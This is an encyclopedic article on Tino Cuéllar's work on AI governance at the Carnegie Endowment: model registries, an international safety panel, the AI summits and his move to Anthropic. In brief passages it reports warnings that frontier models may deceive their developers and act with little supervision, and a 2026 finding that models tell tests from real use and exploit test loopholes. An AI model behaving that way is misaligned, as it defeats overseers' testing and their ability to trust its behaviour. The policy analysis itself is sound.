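# Tino Cuéllar on AI, geopolitics and international governance as president of the Carnegie Endowment

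## Cuéllar's presidency of the Carnegie Endowment, 2021–2026

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who goes by Tino, is an American legal scholar and former judge. From November 2021 to June 2026 he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank based in Washington. In that post he argued for a government register of large AI models and for an international scientific panel on AI safety. He also attended all four global AI summits that governments held between 2023 and 2026. In August 2026 he joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

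Cuéllar was born in Matamoros, Mexico, moved to California at fourteen and became a US citizen at twenty-one. He studied at Harvard and Yale, earned his political science doctorate from Stanford in 2000 and became a member of the faculty there in 2001, according to Stanford University's *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to return to Stanford* (2026). He had begun his career at the Treasury during Bill Clinton's second term, and later took leave from Stanford to work on criminal justice, public health and immigration in Barack Obama's White House. Under Joe Biden, he sat on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, according to Stanford Law School's *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar*. Governor Jerry Brown appointed him to the California Supreme Court in 2015, though he had never been a judge. He stayed until 2021 and earned a reputation as a pragmatist, according to the Daily Journal's *Former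 Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026). Before he came to Carnegie, he had also published on AI as a legal scholar and organised classes on it at Stanford.

Andrew Carnegie founded the Endowment in 1910. It publishes research, advises officials and hosts unofficial talks between experts from rival states. Its press releases end with a notice that it "does not take institutional positions on public policy issues", so Carnegie papers present their authors' views. Cuéllar's proposals on AI were therefore his and his co-authors', and he was not answerable for the conclusions of the scholars who worked under him.

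### Carnegie's work on AI

When the Carnegie Endowment (2021) announced that he would succeed William J. Burns, Cuéllar listed issues he wanted it to work on, including climate change, mass migration, rivalry between great powers and "the impact of evolving technologies on governance and geopolitics". The announcement did not single out AI.

AI had become more prominent at Carnegie by the end of his presidency. In the press release announcing his departure, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) credited him with new programmes on climate and on global order, and said that it "built expertise on artificial intelligence". The difference in wording probably means that the AI work grew inside existing programmes and centres, without a new programme of its own. Stanford Law School likewise says in its biography of him that Carnegie "expanded" its AI research during his tenure. Both accounts are friendly,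 and neither gives a figure for the growth.

Carnegie California is the clearest example of something Cuéllar started. According to the 2021 announcement, one of his first initiatives would be to reopen a West Coast office in Silicon Valley, and Carnegie opened one in Palo Alto, with Ian Klaus as founding director. In 2025 Klaus, Mark Baldassare and four colleagues published the Carnegie California AI Survey; Cuéllar was not an author. In its selection of the year's work, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called it the broadest statewide survey on AI to date.

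In Washington, the Technology and International Affairs Program covers AI, cyber threats, cloud security, influence operations and biotechnology. The Carnegie Endowment's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes work with governments, companies and universities on the international security problems that AI may cause in the next two to five years and in the medium term, which the programme defines as five to ten years. The page for a later strand, *AI x Geopolitics and International Security*, states its purpose more urgently as "reducing dangers of the break-neck race toward advanced AI".

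The China AI Initiative is a project of Carnegie's Asia Program, also in Washington. Its researchers read Chinese-language sources and do fieldwork to follow how China's companies, scientists and officials think about AI. In a paper of 27 August 2024, Sheehan (2024) traced a significant shift over the previous two years in how Chinese AI circles viewed AI safety. He found that Beijing had given safety a higher priority, but that its concerns remained tied to geopolitical competition and the wish to advance technologically. This matters for any plan for international rules, because a government can take a risk seriously and still refuse to slow AI development to reduce it.

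Carnegie's Asia scholars also ran private talks between American and Chinese AI experts. In his letter in the Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report*, Cuéllar wrote that they "continued back-channel dialogues" that year, so the talks had begun earlier. He credited the scholars and did not mention any role of his own. The talks were separate from the work of Carnegie China, a regional research centre that had long operated in Beijing and that Carnegie registered in Singapore during his presidency. Carnegie China took part in a broader round of unofficial US–China dialogue with Tsinghua University in September 2024.

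Carnegie India, in New Delhi, predates Cuéllar's presidency, and the 2021 announcement already lists the city among Carnegie's centres. Rudra Chaudhuri was the centre's director in 2024. It gave Carnegie a standing presence in India, which hosted the fourth AI summit.

Some of his most consequential AI work in these years took place outside Carnegie. At the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, he led a working group on frontier AI with the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The group's 2025 report informed SB 53, a California law on the transparency of advanced AI. According to Dastin (2026), in the Reuters article *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, the law protects whistleblowers, requires high-revenue developers to report on their standards and on incidents, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation.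 Anthropic endorsed the bill.

### Frontier models, testing and safety institutes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it now. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which Carnegie published in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the cost of producing such systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counted five to ten firms in the United States that could do it. They warned that frontier systems, unlike ordinary software, might soon act with little supervision, deceive their users or developers, and help people mount large cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The cyber capability had appeared by April 2026, when, the Daily Journal reported, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had identified security flaws in several major websites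 and operating systems.

Regulators need a firmer definition than "near the top", and most early proposals used computing power, which can be measured by counting the arithmetic steps needed to train a model. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, over an enormous quantity of data. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, which are single steps such as multiplications. Legislators had added a second condition after the bill was introduced, that the computing cost at least $100 million, so that the law would not cover ordinary models as computing grew cheaper.

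Ball and Ramakrishnan think a training threshold is the wrong way to decide which models to regulate. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Much of o1's strength came from computing power used while answering, which a training threshold does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Training computation is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include computing lost when a training run fails and restarts from a saved point, and computing used to make artificial training data. There are many possible answers, and two states could easily choose different ones.

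The paper proposes regulating the company instead, through a law that would apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set level. The law would look at how the firm behaves as a whole, including how it guards its secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. The spending trigger would be cruder in one respect, since a small firm that reached the frontier cheaply would escape it, but it would stay useful longer than a count of operations. The paper also illustrates Carnegie's rule on institutional positions, since Carnegie's president was arguing for a register of models while two of its authors argued that the law should start from developers.

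Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it. Testers might ask it for help with steps in making a pathogen, or have it try to break into a practice computer network. If the model proves too capable, the developer can add safeguards, restrict who may use it or hold it back. For most of Cuéllar's presidency, such testing in the United States depended on the companies' own promises.

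The same paper implies that such tests have limits. A model often does better when it has more computing time to work on a problem, so a tester with a small budget may pass a model that a better-funded attacker could get to do more. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous traits are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A company may therefore have had a dangerous model for months before the release test.

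An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. It is meant to give the state its own technical knowledge, so that officials do not have to rely on a company's claims about what a model can do. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

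### Ties to AI organisations

Towards the end of his presidency, Cuéllar took on formal roles at organisations that build AI. On 15 January 2026, the day Carnegie announced that he would leave, LawZero (2026) named him to its board of directors. LawZero is a Montréal organisation whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. It aims to develop capable AI systems that are safe by design and serve as a public good. The board oversees LawZero's strategy, and its first-year tasks included raising money and securing computing power.

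Six days later, on 21 January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Cuéllar had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects members of the company's board and advises its leadership on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks. Trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose new trustees in consultation with it. The Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said it chose Cuéllar because AI was becoming more important in competition between states and the Trust needed people who understood this. The Trust had already appointed Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

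For about five months, Cuéllar was both president of Carnegie and a trustee with a say in who sat on the board of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Anthropic's announcement mentioned his Carnegie post.

He also sits on the board of Inflection AI, the company behind Pi. Inflection designed the model to connect with people emotionally as well as solve problems, and has set out to bring it to developers and businesses. The Carnegie Endowment's online biography, *Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar*, and Stanford Law School's both list the directorship without a starting date. Carnegie's describes his presidency in the past tense but still lists him as an Anthropic trustee, which dates the text to the summer of 2026. He was on Inflection's board by then, but it is unclear how much of his presidency the directorship overlapped with.

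### Departure

As of January, Cuéllar was to return to Stanford to rejoin the law faculty and direct the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, a residential research institute whose board he had chaired from 2016 to 2021. He was also to succeed John Hennessy, a former president of the university, as head of the Knight-Hennessy Scholars programme for graduate students. According to Carnegie's biography, his presidency ended in June 2026, but Dastin writes that he led the Endowment until July. He took up the Stanford posts in July.

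He held the two Stanford directorships for about a month. On 4 August Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments worldwide. He left the Trust to take the job, and Anthropic's announcement said the remaining trustees would choose his successor by their normal process. Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026) gave 10 August as his last day in both Stanford posts and reported that he was taking leave from the law school. Abby Smith Rumsey, who chaired the research centre's board, said the change "comes as a surprise to all of us", given how short his time there had been, and wished him well. The centre made Lara Tiedens, its former interim director, permanent director on 1 September, according to Social Science Space's *Tiedens Takes Permanent Post Directing CASBS* (2026).

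His new job brought him into two disputes between Anthropic and the US government. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it opposed the use of its technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. In June the Trump administration had ordered the company to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, which Dastin described as a temporary restriction. An Anthropic spokesperson told Dastin that the company had chosen a consensus builder. Oren Cass, a friend of Cuéllar's who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, expected him to be "open-minded" towards the administration's positions.

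The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had already named Avril Haines as its eleventh president on 11 June. Haines, who was Director of National Intelligence under Biden from 2021 to 2025, took office on 28 September.

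## Proposals for a register of AI models and a scientific panel

Governments know only what developers choose to tell them about advanced AI models, and in 2023 Cuéllar put his name to two proposals to address this problem. The first, in July, would have required developers to register their largest models with a national government. The second, in October, was for an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS), which would have summarized the evidence on AI's risks for governments worldwide. Registration would have been required by law within one country, whereas IPAIS would have had no powers and could have worked only if companies and states trusted it.

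### The registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) sets out a three-step plan. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

First, governments would open national registries for generative AI models above a threshold of size and capability. The threshold would be slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so that the rule would cover the next generation of models. In the United States, a secure office in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department could run the registry, and existing export control laws might let it start without new legislation.

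Second, the law would require developers to register and to tell the government, in confidence, a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would not have to hand over the model or the data files. A developer that misled the registry would at least lose its registration.

The third step would enforce that penalty by making it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. The ban would apply to the developer and to the businesses, individuals and public bodies that buy access.

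The European Union was then drafting its AI Act, which would have made developers enter details of such models in a public database and meet other requirements. Hadfield and her co-authors wanted disclosure to be confidential, to protect trade secrets, and to carry no further duties at first. Legislators could require licences later, for instance for models that help run a power grid.

The case for compulsory registration was partly democratic. The authors argued that everyone has a stake in how fast companies release a powerful technology and what tests it must pass first, yet the only people with full information work for companies whose executives must serve their shareholders. They called it "not democratically legitimate" for companies alone to hold this knowledge, however careful they are. This is a good argument for telling someone outside the companies, but a weaker one for a confidential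 registry, which would inform a small number of officials and leave voters to take their word for what it contained. The authors acknowledged that public disclosure might deserve its own rules in future.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a detailed design. Hadfield was one of the four authors. The paper names Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators, so he had a hand in it without being an author. In place of the comparison with GPT-4 it offers example figures, and a developer would have to register a model that met any one of them:

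- Training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations.
- The training data came to at least 10^14 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- The model uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when it runs.
- Training took at least 10^23 operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a dangerous subject or demonstrably makes dangerous work in it easier. The subjects include nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that copy or improve themselves.

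A developer that had trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations would, before releasing it to the public, report the number of parameters, the computing power and hardware used, the amount, type and origin of the data, and an outline of the design and the security around the model. It would also report the model's purpose, how it monitors for misuse after release, and the results of any safety tests, though the registry would not require it to run any. It would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. If it failed to register, it could be fined a share of its annual turnover.

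A hospital that wants to use the model to summarise patients' records would look it up in a public database, which would show only whether the developer had registered it. The hospital could also ask the seller for a digital certificate or a contractual guarantee. If the model should be registered but is not, the hospital would be barred from using it and would risk a fine that increases with how much it has used the model. It would have no such duty for a small program that reads X-rays and falls below every threshold.

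By looking up the model, the hospital would learn who is responsible for it, but not whether its summaries are reliable, because no official would have tested them. McKernon and colleagues suggest giving registered models a visible "stamp of approval", which seems a mistake, since buyers could easily think it certifies that a model is safe.

Any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models exceed it, and a threshold just above GPT-4 would by now fill the registry with unnecessary entries. McKernon and colleagues chose figures that excluded every model released before January 2024, and their limit for training data was about six times the largest amount then known. They expected officials to keep revising the figures and eventually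 replace them with direct tests of what a model can do.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. Officials would therefore probably have to keep revising numbers for some time rather than rely on such tests.

People with bad intentions have a reason not to register. Hadfield and her co-authors expected this, and thought that a rule honest firms could easily follow would make the evaders stand out. That works if the government learns of the unregistered model some other way, such as from a customer who asks for proof of registration and gets none. A criminal group that trains or copies a model for its own use has no customers to ask. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control.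 McKernon and colleagues concede that nobody can cut off access to one after release, and fining the developer would do nothing about the copies. Governments would mostly use a registry to learn about companies that intend to obey the law. This is still useful because established companies build almost all of the most capable models.

Another gap in the design is that developers would not have to register a model until they were ready to release it publicly. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could do harm sooner, if it escaped control during testing or if someone stole it, but they judged that earlier filings would be unreliable and would need a much larger bureaucracy to handle.

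Part of the idea became American policy within months, though there is no sign that the proposal prompted it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report on the security and test results of those with dangerous uses. No model had reached the threshold when McKernon and colleagues wrote almost a year later. Cuéllar called the order "a step in the right direction" in a talk at George Washington University in March 2024, according to The GW Hatchet, the university's student newspaper. In the same talk he cautioned Congress against AI rules that might leave American start-ups less able to compete abroad. That warning is in some tension with a national ban on unregistered models, although a registry that leaves firms free to build what they like is a very light form of federal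 regulation. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

Cuéllar had more confidence in the states, and told the same audience that the federal government should let them fit AI rules to their residents' needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which he led with Li and Chayes, took a "trust but verify" approach in which companies disclose information and outsiders check it. The report favoured protection for whistleblowers and independent testers, a system for reporting harm after release, and thresholds that legislators can revise or replace. It also favoured having companies publish some of what the 2023 registry would have kept confidential, so that journalists and researchers could use it. SB 53, the state law that followed, requires reporting but has nothing like the 2023 proposal's ban on unregistered models.

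Congress has yet to pass a comparable law. By 4 December 2026 its members had proposed three major bills, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. That power is much stronger than the registry's, which would stop a model only if its developer had failed to register it properly. None would override stronger state laws.

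### IPAIS and the climate panel

A national registry would not inform other governments. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), published on 27 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, addressed that gap. Cuéllar's co-authors were Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI; Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; Jason Matheny, who headed the RAND research organisation; the political scientist Ian Bremmer; and the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow.

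They gave the panel seven design principles. Scientists would lead it, and its experts would come from around the world. It would concentrate on safety and security and leave other questions about AI to other bodies. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt able to share detailed information, and it would limit its involvement in politics as far as possible. It would help to develop benchmarks (standard measures of what AI can do) that all countries recognise. It would have stable funding to keep its analysis independent.

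To stay out of politics, IPAIS would have had no power to regulate or make policy. It was meant to produce findings that governments would trust and use in their own decisions. A company also has less reason to hide a problem from people who cannot punish it, and a state can listen to foreign experts without giving up control of its own industry. But IPAIS could not have demanded anything from anyone, so it would have faced the same lack of information that the registry was meant to fix. The published summary describes no way for a registry's confidential files to reach the panel.

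The proposed scientific panel followed the example of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Suleyman and Schmidt (2023) had made the same comparison eight days earlier in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*. The IPCC reviews published research instead of doing its own. Its scientists agree on what that research establishes and where it is uncertain, and report to governments at regular intervals. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted an AI panel to report in the same way on which models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years. They argued that the panel would be cheap and would avoid conflicts of interest by staying out of original research and policy proposals.

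IPAIS left out the half of the IPCC that involves governments. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which grew out of a workshop held by Carnegie and Oxford, describes how representatives of 195 governments approve each IPCC summary for policymakers line by line. A cycle takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to get agreement. But a government that has approved a text cannot easily disown it, and the findings pass more easily into national policy. With scientists in charge and no diplomats, IPAIS would have been faster and freer but would have had less influence over governments.

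Pouget and colleagues also doubted how far the climate comparison holds, because AI's effects are harder to measure and predict and states' strategic interests are more deeply involved. Much of the best data on the newest models belongs to companies, and important research often appears without peer review because the field moves too fast to wait for it. According to the paper, many governments, including those of low-income countries, China and France, worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, and could see a panel devoted to safety as serving someone else's priorities.

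Pouget and colleagues proposed dividing the work between the UN, which would run a slow, broad process in which member states took a large part, and independent scientists elsewhere, who would report every year on the risks of the most advanced systems. This proposal narrows the role of IPAIS more than it refutes the idea. The yearly report is close to what Cuéllar and his co-authors had asked for, but Pouget and colleagues denied that the same body could also win over the world's governments.

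Another objection to IPAIS is that two of its seven authors ran companies whose models it would have assessed. One of those companies, Anthropic, now employs Cuéllar. The design would have suited such firms well because it protected their secrets, left matters such as jobs and copyright to others, and gave the panel no power over the firms. The seven answered that the panel would be free of commercial bias, draw on universities, governments and civil society as well as industry, and have secure funding. Suleyman and Schmidt added that computer scientists and researchers would staff and lead it.

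These are reasonable aims, but the summary contains no rules to secure them, such as a duty to declare financial interests or a bar on judging one's own employer's models. The companies held most of the evidence, which was a practical reason to involve them, and helping to design a panel would not in itself have given them control of it. That would have depended on who chose the members and who paid, and the authors left funding and governance for further discussion.

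### The bodies that exist now

Two international bodies now do much of what IPAIS would have done. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, within days of the IPAIS proposal. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because the field changes a lot in a year, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) provided an update on new capabilities between the two editions.

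The other body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel's first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July.

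There is no evidence that IPAIS led to either of them. Bengio and colleagues trace their mandate to the leaders at Bletchley. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel traces it to an advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023, and to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024.

| IPAIS principle | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Global engagement | Advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations | Members from all five UN regions |
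| Led by science | Writers have full discretion over the text | Members serve in a personal capacity; the UN does not approve findings |
| Focus on safety and security | Risks at the frontier of AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
| Protection of company secrets | Draws on existing research; companies comment on drafts | Draws on existing research |
| No regulatory power | Makes no policy recommendations | Sets no rules and prescribes no policy |
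| Recognised benchmarks | Reviews other people's tests | Reviews other people's tests and finds the methods underdeveloped |
| Stable, independent funding | British government commission, with a secretariat partly in its AI Security Institute | Donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

Bengio's report is the closer match. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition, but none of their staff is listed as a writer. Scott Singer of Carnegie was one of the writers, and Cuéllar was an informal reviewer. The report lacks the secure, independent base intended for IPAIS because it depends heavily on one government. Its 2026 list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

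The UN panel has a standing mandate and a wider membership. It also covers a far wider range of subjects, including schools, farming and human rights. But it may not examine military AI, one of the matters on which rival states most need agreed facts. IPAIS's principles did not exclude military AI.

When the UN set up its panel, it did not follow Pouget and colleagues' advice to give governments a large part in the writing. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that developing countries, for which he had negotiated, wanted a link between governments and the panel, while richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. So both new bodies are led by experts and report quickly, and no government has to approve their findings. The United States objected to the UN panel's existence, and the panel can do little to answer that objection with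 scientific evidence, however good. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", Euronews (2026) reported.

The UN also has not settled the question of the panel's independence from industry. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Members must disclose their interests, but *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticised the panel for publishing neither individual declarations nor the amounts its donors gave. The paper added that this is not evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum had sat on the advisory body that recommended the panel.

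They criticize the panel more sharply for its use of evidence. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relies heavily on figures from developers, or from people close to them, for its own claims about what AI can do. It may have had little choice. Its report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a risk may arrive too late for governments to act on it. That delay will be worst for experts who can read only what companies release, and neither body has the power to make companies release more. A registry would have had that power, but Cuéllar and his co-authors designed it to keep most of the information it collected confidential.

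## His account of the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to Delhi

Both of the 2023 proposals needed governments to act, and from that November governments could discuss AI at a new series of international summits. Cuéllar attended all four and gave two main accounts of them. Carnegie published his essay *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) a week after the Bletchley Park meeting. In April 2026 Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India interviewed him about the whole series for a podcast, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026), which has a machine-generated transcript. He was enthusiastic in the essay, but in the podcast he was defending the summits against people who thought they had achieved little.

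### Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Cuéllar called it "a major diplomatic breakthrough" and credited it with a joint commitment by 28 governments and leading AI companies to test advanced models before release. He also credited it with Britain's new AI Safety Institute and, more important in his view, with support for a scientific report led by Bengio. He thought the relationships formed there mattered about as much as the commitments. Many of the ministers were the first in their countries to be responsible for digital policy, and many delegates were meeting for the first time.

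Cuéllar wrongly wrote that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the testing commitment. All four appear in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the general text agreed by 28 countries and the European Union. The Declaration affirms that developers of powerful systems have a strong responsibility for ensuring their safety, including by testing them, and it lists testing tools among the subjects for national policy. The plan for governments and companies to work together on testing is in a separate document from the summit's second day, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It names ten countries, the EU and ten companies, but none of the four countries Cuéllar listed.

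He seems to have merged the two texts, since the figure of 28 governments comes from the Declaration. The mistake matters most in China's case, because a testing agreement that included China would have been a far bigger achievement than one among the United States and its partners.

The countries and companies that did back the testing plan also promised less than he implied. They recognised the importance of collaborating on tests and accepted that models should be tested before and after release. The governments planned to share results where they safely could. No company had to submit a model for testing or hold back one that did badly. The plan was still a change because, as the UK government pointed out in its press release, governments had accepted a role in seeing that outside testing happens. By April 2026 Cuéllar listed assured testing of every frontier model among the things the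 world still lacked.

He also claimed some of the credit for Carnegie, writing that its staff had worked behind the scenes with the British government to support parts of the summit and identify the critical issues. They had argued for an international panel of experts and a commitment to test models before release, helped sketch out an AI institute, and advised on how to make it succeed. Carnegie was one of a few civil society groups in the final closed session, with Sunak, US Vice President Kamala Harris, other leaders and the heads of AI companies. The questions there included what makes a model dangerous enough to need special treatment, how to involve China, and how to check that countries keep their commitments.

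Cuéllar is describing his own organisation's influence, and neither the Declaration nor the testing statement mentions Carnegie. His claim is plausible because Carnegie took part in a small gathering and the summit produced versions of what Carnegie had asked for, but it is hard to tell how much of that would have happened anyway.

### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Looking back in 2026, Cuéllar thought Bletchley had put AI on the world's agenda and the Seoul summit of May 2024 had brought in the companies. Sixteen of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. They promised to publish, before the next summit, how they would manage severe risks and at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

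Cuéllar told Singh that companies had accepted these terms partly out of self-interest, since people adopt a technology faster when they trust it. Drivers want electric cars whose batteries do not explode, and shoppers want secure online payments. He added that companies can act quickly where governments may take years. The argument from self-interest is stronger for faults that hurt customers than for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because the weapon's victims may never have bought anything from the company.

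The declaration from the Seoul summit mostly repeated Bletchley's, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. The main addition was a plan, signed by ten countries and the EU, for AI safety institutes to cooperate as a network. Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced institutes of their own, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. A wider group of 27 countries and the EU, including India and Indonesia but not China or Brazil, backed the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

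The Paris summit of February 2025 shifted the focus to economic opportunity. Seven months earlier, Carnegie's Pouget (2024) had written in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had given frontier risks a lower priority. Cuéllar called the shift "predictable and reasonable". He thought Europe's privacy laws had given the world the impression that Europeans saw themselves mainly as regulators. France had AI companies such as Mistral and wanted to show that Europe could also build AI. He particularly liked ROOST, a philanthropy-backed project announced in Paris that makes open-source safety tools for companies that cannot afford to develop their own. He saw it as proof that a summit could serve both safety and business.

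*The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) records that about 60 signatories backed the final statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. The text endorsed international governance to keep AI open, ethical, safe and trustworthy. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to The Cipher Brief's *At Paris AI Summit, Speed v Risk*. Britain objected instead that the text was too unclear about global governance and did too little on national security.

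Singh asked Cuéllar how a series built on consensus could carry on after that. He answered with a list of what already existed:

- a network of safety institutes, including the American one, which had survived a change of administration under a new name
- the UN's scientific panel
- the companies' own plans for managing risk
- transparency laws in New York and California

The list is fair, but it doesn't really answer her question, because the UN panel came out of a separate UN process and state legislators passed the two laws. The summits deserve much more credit for the network of institutes, which shows that useful work can continue when a government refuses to sign a communiqué.

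The Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first in a developing country. By Singh's figures, half a million people came and more than 80 countries signed the declaration. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, was one of them. Cuéllar recalled that Bletchley had involved no more than a couple of hundred people. The earlier summits had two audiences, senior decision-makers and a somewhat larger circle of experts. Delhi added students, company founders, and Indian state officials who wanted to know what AI would do to public services. They talked about crop yields, jobs, and models that work in many languages, by voice, on modest computing power.

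On 20 February Cuéllar moderated a panel in the official programme with Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, Joanna Hill of the World Trade Organization and Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026) is also machine-made. Georgieva estimated that AI could add 0.8 percentage points to global growth, and that it would affect 40% of jobs in emerging markets and 60% in advanced economies. Hill thought trade could spread the technology to poorer countries, though economies that depend on cheap labour had reason to worry. Teo argued that it was unrealistic to expect AI regulation alone to prevent inequality, and that people also needed help with housing, health care and changing jobs. Cuéllar agreed, saying that nobody would try to fix health care only by regulating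 medicines. He added that rules that make a product safe can also help it spread.

He closed the panel by recalling that people had called for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency after ChatGPT appeared. He said nobody talked about that any more, and he took this as a mature recognition that existing institutions could handle much of the problem. In his 2023 essay he had been keener on building institutions, and cited the international aviation safety system, which rests on a treaty and a UN agency, as an example of what AI would need.

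Carnegie was still discussing the question in September 2026, after Cuéllar had left, when it held the event *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Patrick, Singer and Velasco, 2026) on whether the UN or anyone else could provide such guardrails while the United States and China compete. In November, the UN Secretary-General called on countries to set up AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

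### Promises without enforcement

Critics say that nobody enforces the summits' declarations, that companies can drop their promises, and that the events are mainly photo opportunities for politicians. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported complaints that the Paris statement lacked specifics and could not be enforced.

When Singh put this criticism to Cuéllar, he said he would rather live in a world with these summits than without them. He pointed to the eradication of smallpox, the fall in the number of nuclear weapons from 70,000 to about 12,000, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. All of these took many meetings, some of which seemed to accomplish nothing at the time, before the breakthroughs came.

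The ozone example is the most useful of the three, but it only partly supports his case. The 1987 Montreal Protocol bound its members to cut production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals on a timetable, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The AI summits have produced nothing like that. The ozone talks also began weakly, which supports his case, with a 1985 convention that required no cuts. But the binding treaty followed two and a half years later, and the AI summits have gone on longer than that without opening negotiations on binding duties.

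The other two examples are less like AI. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, made many of their nuclear cuts under treaties with inspections. Nobody stood to make money from keeping smallpox, whereas companies and governments expect to gain a great deal from more powerful AI. He also picked three successes, and many international meetings have achieved nothing.

The Seoul commitments are the best test of whether companies keep voluntary promises, and the record is mixed. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted twelve companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in the previous year, so a good number had at least put their policies in writing. In August 2025, however, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of the safety testing only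 weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

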